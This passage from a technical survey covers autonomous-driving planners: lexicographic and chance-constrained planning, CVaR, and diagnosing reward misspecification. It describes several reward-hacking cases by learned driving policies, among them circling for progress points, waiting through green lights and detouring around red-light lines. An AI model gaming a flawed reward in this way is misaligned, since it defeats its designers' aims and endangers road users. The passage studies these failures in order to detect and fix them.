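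Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosen the ordering with slack, a small loss that the planner may accept on a higher objective to improve a lower one. If Q₁ is the value of an action for the first objective, the planner keeps every action a for which

max Q₁(b, a′) − Q₁(b, a) ≤ η

and picks the best of these for the second objective. Setting η to (1 − γ) · δ ensures that the total loss on the first objective never exceeds δ. Without slack, they point out, exact ties are so rare that the lower objectives would hardly ever matter.

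Their driving experiment planned routes through ten American cities for a car that could drive itself only on larger roads. A sensor indicated whether the driver was tired and was correct 75% of the time. The first objective was to minimize travel time, and the second was to use autonomous driving where possible, especially when the driver was tired. Slack let the car take a slightly longer route to reach roads where it could drive itself.

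The same method can rank collision risk first. In the junction example, a slack of 0.7 percentage points would select creeping, as the limit did. The slack and the limit differ when every action carries some risk. If the safest action has a 2% risk, a 0.7% limit rules out every action, while the slack allows any action with a risk up to 2.7%. An ordering therefore always produces an action, but it doesn't guarantee a level of safety.

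Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trained a car in CARLA to cross junctions with five ranked objectives: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They warn that a strict ordering could keep the car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance, so they treat actions with nearly equal scores as ties. In the densest traffic, their best version collided in 35% of runs, compared with 54% for a similar learner trained on a weighted sum. It completed 64% of runs, compared with 43% for the other learner. The car picks at random among the actions that remain after the ranking, which raises the same objections as random mixing under a limit.

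Some designs convert a ranking back into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each lower level by a further factor of less than 1. Progress ranks high because a car may learn never to move if progress has too little weight. This reward lowered collision rates by 21% on average compared with other rewards. But with weights, a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss on a higher level.

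*LexiSafe* (2026) keeps the levels separate by training in phases on recorded data. Its tests in the MetaDrive driving simulator first put crash avoidance ahead of speed control and then reversed the order. Training followed the order the designer specified each time.

### Removing unsafe actions

Sunberg and Kochenderfer prevent the ego vehicle from crashing on their simulated freeway with a rule outside the reward. At every step, the planner assumes that the vehicle ahead may immediately brake at its physical limit of 8 metres per second squared. It calculates the highest acceleration that would still let the ego vehicle stop in time and removes every action that exceeds it. It also removes lane changes that would lead to a crash.

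Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and each step lasts 0.75 seconds. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for one step before braking, it needs 78.75 metres to stop. The car ahead needs 56.25 metres, so with the 20-metre gap the ego vehicle has 76.25 metres available. Holding speed is therefore unsafe, and the ego vehicle must slow by at least 0.8 metres per second squared (calculated from the rule).

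The planner always has a braking action that satisfies the rule. But this guarantee depends on the simulation also preventing other drivers from crashing. On a real road, someone could cut in too closely, or the car ahead could hit something and stop faster than its brakes allow.

Removing dangerous actions after the search is less effective than removing them during it. Suppose a planner simulates an action ten times. Six runs continue safely and return −20 each, while four continue with a dangerous shortcut and return −4 each. The average is −13.6, so the planner prefers this action to an alternative worth −16. If a safety rule later forbids the shortcut, the action is worth only −20 and the alternative was better. Zhitnikov and Indelman fix this by deleting dangerous actions from the tree during the search and subtracting their contribution from the averages. In simulations of general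 planning problems, their method found much safer actions than a multiplier-based search, even with very few simulations, and scored better on the main objective.

Deleting an action because of a few samples can also be a mistake. If the limit is 0.7% and the planner simulates an action 100 times, a single collision puts the estimated risk at 1%. The planner would therefore delete an action with a true risk of 0.1% about 10% of the time, and keep one with a true risk of 1% 37% of the time.

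### Planning for the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. For a loss L and a level β, such as 0.95, the formula is

CVaR(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, L − η)] / (1 − β) }

The best η is the threshold at which the worst outcomes begin. The planner can minimise CVaR or limit it. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) requires the CVaR of the safety violation to be zero or less. This limit keeps the probability of a violation to at most 1 − β and also accounts for how severe the worst cases are.

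The CVaR level has to suit how rare collisions are. A 1% chance of losing 100 points and a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 both have an average loss of 1 point. Over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the first loses 100 points on average and the second 1,000, so CVaR favours the first. Over the worst 5%, both lose 20 on average. When every collision falls within the worst 5%, CVaR multiplies the collision penalty by 20, and a planner using it would still never select creeping in the junction example.

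Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and a smaller fraction requires more samples. If a planner simulates 500 futures, the worst 0.1% is less than one future. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest applying CVaR to how far a robot would intrude into an obstacle, which measures how bad a collision would be. This is a better use of CVaR than applying it to a count of crashes, which the search rarely samples.

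Evidence from driving is limited. In one version of their CARLA experiment, Abouelazm and colleagues ranked actions by CVaR, and the car collided in 74% of runs in dense traffic. It collided in 51% when they compared the full range of outcomes with the same tolerance for ties. They attribute the difference to noise and to the information lost by reducing the outcomes to one number, so the result may reflect how hard CVaR is to learn.

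*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) applies risk-sensitive tree search to a vehicle choosing a route over seven steps, where some roads occasionally have very high travel costs. The task has no other traffic, so it doesn't test collision avoidance.

### The case for limits and the objections

A limit is easier to state and audit than a penalty. A regulator could require a collision risk below 0.1% per left turn and compare the planner's predictions with its collision record. A penalty of 2,000 points means little without the other weights, and its effect changes whenever an engineer adds a comfort term, while the limit stays the same.

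Designers still have to choose the limit, and it can hide a poor trade-off. In the junction example, the 0.7% limit corresponds to a λ of 1,600 seconds per collision. At official US prices, even a crash that only damages property is worth about 1.1 million seconds, roughly 700 times as much. Designers who use limits should also check the multiplier. A limit also lets the planner use its full risk allowance to save a tenth of a second, yet forbids a slightly higher risk to save an hour. Keeping a collision penalty alongside the limit fixes the first of these two problems by giving the planner a reason to stay well below the limit.

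Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, combine the two in this way, but they focus on a second objection, that the limit is only as reliable as the predictions. They simulated a small robot driving through a corridor among pedestrians. When its predictions are overconfident, a plan can meet the limit by the planner's estimate and still cause collisions. When they are underconfident, the robot may not move at all.

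A planner that greatly overestimates uncertainty can even rate dangerous plans as safe. If it spreads the probability of a pedestrian's position evenly over 100 square metres, it calculates a 0.5% chance that she is in any given half square metre. A 0.7% limit on collision risk could then allow the robot to drive through that spot, although she may be standing there.

Collision penalties depend on predictions in the same way, but a stated probability has the advantage that engineers can test it. Serfling and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise). When collisions are very rare, this test still needs an enormous number of trials.

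There may also be no action that meets the limit, for example when a child runs into the road just ahead. The obvious fallback is to minimise the collision risk, or the expected harm if every option is likely to end in a collision. The method of Lee and colleagues does something similar without a separate rule. Its multiplier keeps rising until it reaches a fixed maximum, so the planner acts on a very large collision penalty.

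The most serious objection is that small risks add up. A car that takes a 0.1% collision risk at each of 100 junctions has a 9.5% chance of at least one collision. With a 0.7% risk at each junction, the chance is 50%. Suppose a car crosses two junctions per kilometre and all its injury risk arises there. To match the human benchmark of one injury crash per 410,000 km, it would need a limit of about 1 in 820,000 per junction. A search that samples a few thousand futures would almost never include a crash that rare.

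A planner can set a collision risk limit for the whole trip and divide it among its decisions. If the predictions are right and the parts add up to no more than the limit, the trip stays within it. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* derives a bound of this kind for a controller that replans repeatedly. However, successive plans cover many of the same seconds, so adding up their risks counts some of the risk several times and makes the car more cautious than necessary.

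Letting the planner divide the risk allowance freely would save more time, but it could then use most of the allowance at one busy crossing. The people there would bear more risk because the rest of the trip was quiet. Limiting the risk at each crossing as well as over the whole trip would prevent this but add some delay.

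## Specification errors and reward hacking

A car that pushes into a gap that is too small may have a reward function that undervalues safety. It may also be acting on a wrong prediction, or its search may have missed a better plan. An onlooker can't tell these causes apart, and each needs a different fix.

A misspecified reward function ranks some outcomes differently from how the people it is meant to serve would rank them. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on such a reward while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when the agent is correctly optimising a flawed reward. In model exploitation, the behaviour scores well only because the planner's predictions are wrong, and the reward itself may be sound.

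### Telling the causes apart

Knox and colleagues suggest checking suspicious driving by comparing the estimated return of the observed trajectory with that of a version changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the observed trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

A POMDP planner allows a second comparison, because it contains its own model of the world. An engineer can score both plans in the most realistic simulator available, then score them again under the planner's own predictions, using far more samples than the planner can afford on the road. The results point to a cause:

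- If the bad plan scores higher in both, the reward function is at fault.
- If the corrected plan scores higher in realistic simulation but the bad plan scores higher under the planner's model, the predictions are at fault.
- If the corrected plan scores higher in both, the search missed it.

If the bad plan scores highest only in realistic simulation, the reward is wrong and the planner has also failed to find the plan that scores highest under its own model.

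Suppose a car pushes into traffic instead of waiting three more seconds for a safe gap. Under Bouton and colleagues' weights, waiting loses 60 points, and a crash scores 2,100 points less than an arrival. The risks in the table are invented, and the table ignores the fact that a crash ends the delay penalty early.

| True collision risk | Risk in the planner's model | Advantage of pushing in, realistic simulation | Advantage of pushing in, planner's model | Likely cause |
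|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | +39 | +39 | Reward function |
| 5% | 0.5% | −45 | +50 | Prediction model |
| 5% | 5% | −45 | −45 | Search |

A designer who sees only how the car drives might raise the collision penalty in all three cases. In the second, the penalty would have to rise from 2,000 to 11,900 points before the planner chose to wait, which would make the car nearly six times as cautious wherever its predictions were already right. In the third, a higher penalty has no effect if the search never samples the collision. A quicker check for that case is to give the planner much more search time and see whether it chooses a different action.

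The comparison needs many runs because a sound decision can still end in a crash by chance. With a 5% collision risk and 1,000 runs, the estimated advantage has a standard error of about 14 points, small enough to distinguish −45 from zero. Other simulated road users must also be able to react to the corrected plan, or the estimate will be wrong.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a text on machine learning, distinguishes flawed scoring rules from simulated worlds with bugs or missing constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds faults in the observations and in the actions. Engineers should therefore confirm that the car carried out the planner's chosen action before they examine the reward.

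### Missing terms

Bouton and colleagues' reward has no penalty for making other vehicles brake. On right turns, other traffic spent an average of 0.37 seconds braking under the POMDP policy, compared with 0.12 seconds under the simple time-gap rule.

The planner crossed 0.08 seconds sooner than the rule, a gain of 1.6 points. The rule would have scored higher if the reward had subtracted more than about 6.3 points for each second of braking by others (calculated from the published averages), less than a third of what the planner loses for a second of its own delay. The planner's advantage therefore depended on counting a second of other people's braking for much less than a second of its own delay. With such a term, however, the planner would have driven differently and might still have outscored the rule.

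Sunberg and Kochenderfer avoid this on their simulated freeway by penalising hard braking by any vehicle. The term is crude, because the penalty is the same whether one car brakes hard or five do at once, and there is no penalty for braking just below the threshold. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) instead subtracts 5 points from the vehicle that makes another brake hard. For each sudden brake within 50 metres of the merge, it also subtracts 1 point from a shared reward. Penalising the vehicle responsible is fairer, but it requires a rule for deciding which vehicle caused the braking.

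Collisions can be rare even when the reward function lacks a term it needs. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of learned merging, found that a policy that ignored surrounding drivers' goals could cause few collisions but still be neither socially acceptable nor safe enough for real roads. When the reward included those drivers' interests, the time to collision with the car behind exceeded 10 seconds in almost all merges. The merging car still averaged 24.1 metres per second on a road with an entry speed of 26.

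Whether a term is missing also depends on where the car drives. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so they left out any penalty for failing to stop. In the CARLA simulator, which enforces stop signs, the policy often drove through them. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was nobody to yield to. In 24%, the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place. In the other 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The missing stop-sign term explains the first two groups well, but the last group also involves a failure to yield.

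### Proxy terms and unsafe shaping

Designers often reward something that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues describe a racing-game car that Jaritz and colleagues trained with this reward:

r = v · (cos α − d)

Here v is the car's speed along the lane, α the angle between its heading and the lane, and d its distance from the middle of the road. If d is in metres, a car pointing straight ahead one metre from the middle earns nothing, however fast it goes. Racing drivers cut across bends because that line is faster, but this reward penalises a car for doing so. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their cars didn't take the best lines, partly because the cars always tried to stay in the centre. One of their other formulas penalises distance from the middle only when d exceeds half the road's width, which leaves the car free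 to choose its line.

The proxy is a form of reward shaping, since it rewards a way of driving instead of a result. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly used shaping, 2 arguably did, and 4 did not. The shaped rewards favoured overtaking, steering straight and keeping away from other vehicles, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Of the ten papers they studied closely, eight clearly used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that it would leave the best policy unchanged, such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only two acknowledged using shaping.

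Any term in a reward function can conflict with the others. A fuel cost, for instance, discourages accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that people really want to save fuel, so a correctly weighted fuel cost is outweighed when a collision is at stake. Giving up some fuel for safety, or some safety for fuel, can improve the overall outcome. A shaping term has no such value of its own, so a planner that maximises it can make the outcome worse by any standard its designers hold.

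The harm a proxy does depends on its size. One of the surveyed rewards penalises lane changes, which could keep a car beside an erratic driver. Cai and Hsu's POMDP planner also deducts 4 points for a lane change, but it deducts 9,500 for a collision at 3 metres per second. It would therefore stay in its lane only if moving away lowered the collision risk by less than about 0.04 percentage points. This distortion is small, but a risk of that size is still far larger than official prices for time and injury would justify.

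Proxies can also fail when the designer tries to take other drivers into account. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies a simulated motorway where the aim is to shorten everyone's commute but the reward is the average speed of all cars. The controlled car learns to stop permanently on the slip road. In an example with invented numbers, 16 cars are on the motorway and 4 are on the slip road. If the 4 merge, all 20 drive at 18 metres per second. If the first of the 4 stops and blocks the rest, the 16 drive at 25 metres per second and the average rises to 20, but the 4 on the slip road never arrive.

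*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the same kind of traffic task to distinguish three errors. A reward can give the right quantities the wrong weights, measure the right concept by the wrong quantity, or measure it in too small an area. Replacing commute time with speed is an error of the second kind, and monitoring speed only near the merge is one of the third. Both errors lowered the true reward and changed behaviour abruptly, so a designer may get no gradual warning. Lengthening a planner's search can have a similar effect, because the longer horizon can include an advantage of bad driving that the shorter one left out.

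### Progress loopholes

If a car gains points for getting closer to its destination and loses none for moving away, it can collect points by driving in circles. At 1 point per metre, each lap of a circle 20 metres across earns 20 points. Twenty-five laps earn as much as completing a 500-metre trip, and the car can keep circling to earn more. Subtracting 1 point for each metre the car moves away brings the total for a lap to zero.

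Planners that control only the speed along a fixed path can collect reward by waiting, though not by driving in circles. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy trained with Roach, a popular reward function that rewards the car for driving at the ideal speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed as they approached green lights.

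The minimally corrected trajectory here is to drive on at green. Under the Roach reward, it can score less than waiting, which shows that the reward is the cause. A speed term that is zero at the target speed and negative below it would remove the gain from waiting, since a car stopped at a red light would score zero on that term.

Rewarding partial progress causes a subtler problem. Suppose a reward gives up to 100 points per trip, in proportion to the distance covered. A car that always stops halfway averages 50 points, and so does a car that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer a ride service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them halfway.

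Adding a goal reward of 100 points separates the two cars, since the first still averages 50 and the second now averages 100. The added reward doesn't determine how much a partial trip is worth. A passenger going to a pharmacy may want a snack or may urgently need medicine, and the planner seldom has that information.

### Harm counted twice or too cheaply

Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the ego vehicle twice. This double counting can change which of two accidents receives the larger penalty.

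| Accident | Damage to ego vehicle | Other damage | True cost | Cost with ego damage counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a post | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Scraping a parked car | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |

The planner would choose to scrape the parked car, although hitting the post does less harm. The better fix is to split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other objects and damage to the ego vehicle, then remove the last part, which the repair term already covers. The repair term should stay because it also discourages driving that wears out the vehicle. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly left following distance out of the comfort term in their 2025 reward because their risk term already covered it.

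The opposite error is to penalise some collisions too lightly. Cai and Hsu's planner deducts only 500 points for a collision if the ego vehicle is stationary. Suppose the vehicle can edge out and stop in a cyclist's path, which saves five seconds but leaves a 10% chance that she rides into it at 5 metres per second. The expected collision penalty is 50 points. Standing still for those five seconds instead loses 200 points if the planner's steps last a tenth of a second, or 60 if they last a third, so blocking the cyclist scores higher than waiting in both cases.

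Using the closing speed instead would raise the expected penalty to 2,550 points, and the vehicle would wait. A flatter penalty, which varies less with speed, also reduces the problem. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward function penalizes a collision at a standstill half as much as one at top speed, while Cai and Hsu's planner penalizes it 1/73 as much. But a flatter penalty also weakens the incentive to brake before an unavoidable collision.

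### Cars that never enter the traffic

Excessive caution should be diagnosed in the same way as recklessness. Suppose a car at a busy junction keeps passing up gaps and would have to wait another 60 seconds for one its planner rates as safe. With Bouton and colleagues' weights, the wait loses 1,200 points. The planner predicts that other cars will hold their speed whatever the car does, so it puts the collision risk of entering now at 70%, for an expected loss of 1,470 points. In reality, other drivers would slow down slightly and the risk is 1%, for an expected loss of 21 points.

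Waiting scores higher than entering under the planner's model but lower in realistic simulation. The error is therefore in the prediction model, and lowering the collision penalty would be the wrong fix.

A reward function can also lead a car to never move if waiting reduces the reward too little. Abouelazm and colleagues chose not to penalise runs that reach the time limit, because a car must sometimes wait a long time for others to pass. They gave progress a high weight to keep the car from waiting forever. At most 1% of their cars timed out in any test, far fewer than crashed, so a time-out penalty would have addressed a rare failure.

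### Exploiting the planner's predictions

If a planner assumes that other drivers will always yield, its simulations show no collisions when it forces its way into traffic, so the collision penalty never applies.

A common traffic model makes this mistake easy. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) calculates how a driver accelerates or brakes behind the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²)

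Here, a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the desired speed, g the gap to the vehicle in front and g* the desired gap. The exponent δ is usually 4. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, g* is a minimum distance plus v times the driver's preferred time gap.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer model a normal driver with a maximum acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared, a desired speed of 33.3 metres per second, a minimum distance of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead of such a driver when both are doing 20 metres per second, the driver wants a gap of 32 metres, and the formula gives braking of about 13 metres per second squared, though their simulation caps it at 8. A planner that used the formula without a cap would predict a safe merge that depended on the driver behind paying attention and braking harder than the car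 can.

A penalty for making others brake hard gives some protection here, because it lowers the merge's reward even when the planner predicts no crash. Without it, a planner that wrongly predicts no crash applies neither a collision penalty nor a braking penalty to the merge.

Other simulators include drivers who refuse to yield. In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021), conservative drivers give way when the ego car moves in front of them, while aggressive ones ignore it and hit it. Under Bouton and colleagues' weights, forcing a way in to save five seconds is worth the risk only if fewer than about 1 driver in 21 is aggressive. A planner that assumes every driver is conservative would force its way in every time. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) gives each simulated driver two random thresholds,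 which determine whether the driver reacts to the ego car and how.

The most direct measurement so far is Huang and colleagues' left-turn test. The planner that assumed the other car would yield had a near collision in 43% of trials, while the planner that allowed that the car might or might not yield had none.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured a milder form of the error by changing how much the simulated drivers varied. Their planner assumed, for example, that preferred time gaps ranged from 1 to 2 seconds. Performance fell markedly when the actual range was wider, as wide as 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but fell little when it was narrower. They therefore recommend that planners assume too much variety rather than too little. The simulated drivers never crash, so the experiment measures hard braking, slow traffic and missed lane changes, but not how many collisions a wrong assumption would cause.

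Engineers can look for exploitation by running the same planner in several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* uses recorded cars that never react, IDM cars that brake for whatever is ahead, and cars controlled by a neural network trained on human driving. If a planner does well among IDM cars and badly among recorded ones, it may be relying on others to make room. But recorded cars are less accommodating than real drivers and will hit a vehicle that a person would have avoided. *CaRL*'s learned policy scored 91.3 on nuPlan with non-reactive traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, so it shows no sign of depending on whether other cars react in those everyday scenes.

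IDM traffic isn't reliable for evaluating merges. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, notes that IDM doesn't inherently account for interactions between lanes and can create unrealistic situations. For training, *DriveZero* (2026) adds sudden braking to a mix of recorded and IDM traffic. It marks 3% of the vehicles ahead as candidates, and each candidate has a 5% chance of starting an emergency stop every 0.2 seconds, so about 92% of candidates would brake within ten seconds. This prepares a policy for rare emergency stops ahead, but not for a driver in the next lane who won't let it merge.

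A planner with a learned value estimate can also exploit errors in that estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes policies that choose unfamiliar actions only because a network has wrongly predicted a high value for them. A plan based on such an error may look good in the planner's own model until the engineer replaces the network's estimate with a longer simulation.

### What the other checks found

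Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Four test the reward's values directly, and failing any of them indicates a real fault. These are the comparison of a crash with a parked car, the distance driven per collision, and the checks for unsafe shaping and for loopholes. The other four, which look for missing terms, redundant terms, trial-and-error design and an incomplete description of the problem, give only a warning.

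Only 1 of the 10 papers studied closely thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Without this information, a reader can't apply the other checks.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers it reviewed, apart from a limitation that Jaritz and colleagues had reported themselves. It suggests that trial and error may explain this, since a designer who saw a car circling would change the reward until it stopped. Trial and error may still miss faults that don't show up in the designer's own tests and appear only on another road or when the planner searches more thoroughly.

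In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues object that driving is too complex for engineers to realistically carry out such checks by hand. They call for automatic validation, starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenes. POMDP planners are well suited to this because they can simulate alternatives to their own plans. A test program could delay an action by a second or remove a lane change, score both versions in thousands of scenes, and show people the pairs whose scores differ greatly. People would still have to judge which drive was better.

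### Recent evidence from learned policies

The newest evidence, from 2025 and 2026, comes mostly from learned driving policies. It applies to POMDP planners when the reward is at fault, but less directly when the learning process is at fault.

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalising risk before a collision helps. Their risk term depends on the distance to other vehicles and on how much room each vehicle would need to stop. They trained policies in CARLA with and without this term and tested them at junctions not used in training.

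| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Off-road without risk term | Off-road with risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but more cars left the road, which offset between 38% and 54% of the fall. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off. It may instead be a side effect of reward shaping, since a car can reduce the risk term at every step by moving away from others, even if it leaves the road. Total failures still fell at every density, so the risk term was useful overall. It is less useful in a planner that already simulates possible collisions.

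*CaRL* instead removes most of the terms and doesn't specify how the car should drive. The reward at each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by factors below 1 for minor faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't collect unlimited reward in a loop or at a red light.

With small training batches, the simple reward was harder to learn from, reaching a driving score of 21 compared with 34 for the Roach reward. With batches four times as large, the simple reward reached 38 and Roach fell to 2, because the Roach policy got stuck not driving on many routes. After training on 300 million samples, the simple reward reached 64.

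A simple reward can still weight collisions poorly. Under *CaRL*'s formula, a crash at the start of the route loses up to 100 points of progress and incurs a 1-point penalty, while a crash with only 2 points of the route left loses at most 3 points in total. The highest-scoring drive has no collisions, as the designers intended, but the reward doesn't give a sensible trade-off when every available plan carries some risk. Using this reward in a POMDP planner would make the car drive least carefully just before it arrived.

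Sisask and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking in a policy trained by self-play, that is, by driving among copies of itself. Their simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing the line on red. Some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

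The other 84% of violations came from a difference between two rules, not from reward hacking. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalised cars that had crossed the line earlier but were not yet fully inside the junction when the light changed. Extending the line across the whole road would close the loophole, but it wouldn't make the two rules match.

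Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, had very few red-light violations even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its reward treated traffic lights much as theirs did. One system can therefore exploit a loophole that another leaves unused. On one set of CARLA routes, Gigaflow had a driving score of 93 and their better-travelled policy scored 29, although the two had broadly similar collision rates. Most of the gap came from other failures, which a test that counted only collisions would have missed.

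Gigaflow also reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives crash rates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures aren't comparable with Gigaflow's, because its cars drove among copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps.

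Sisask and colleagues saw a possible example of poor coordination in the CARLA simulator. Their car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Their car and the approaching vehicle both braked in time, but then neither gave way. A reward function that counted only collisions would score this as a success.

### Tracing a road incident to a reward function

None of these studies traces an incident on a public road to a planner's reward function. Their evidence comes from simulators and a racing game. Bouton and colleagues mention a near-accident at a junction during the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, but they connect it with hand-written decision rules, not a reward.

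A crash report would seldom be enough to link a crash to an error in the reward function. Investigators would also need the planner's belief at the time, the reward function and its settings, the prediction model, and the estimated value of each action, with collision penalties separated from the other terms. With those records, they could compare the plan the car followed with a corrected one. Without them, they could not tell whether the reward function gave too much weight to a few seconds of delay or the prediction model wrongly predicted that the other driver would stop.
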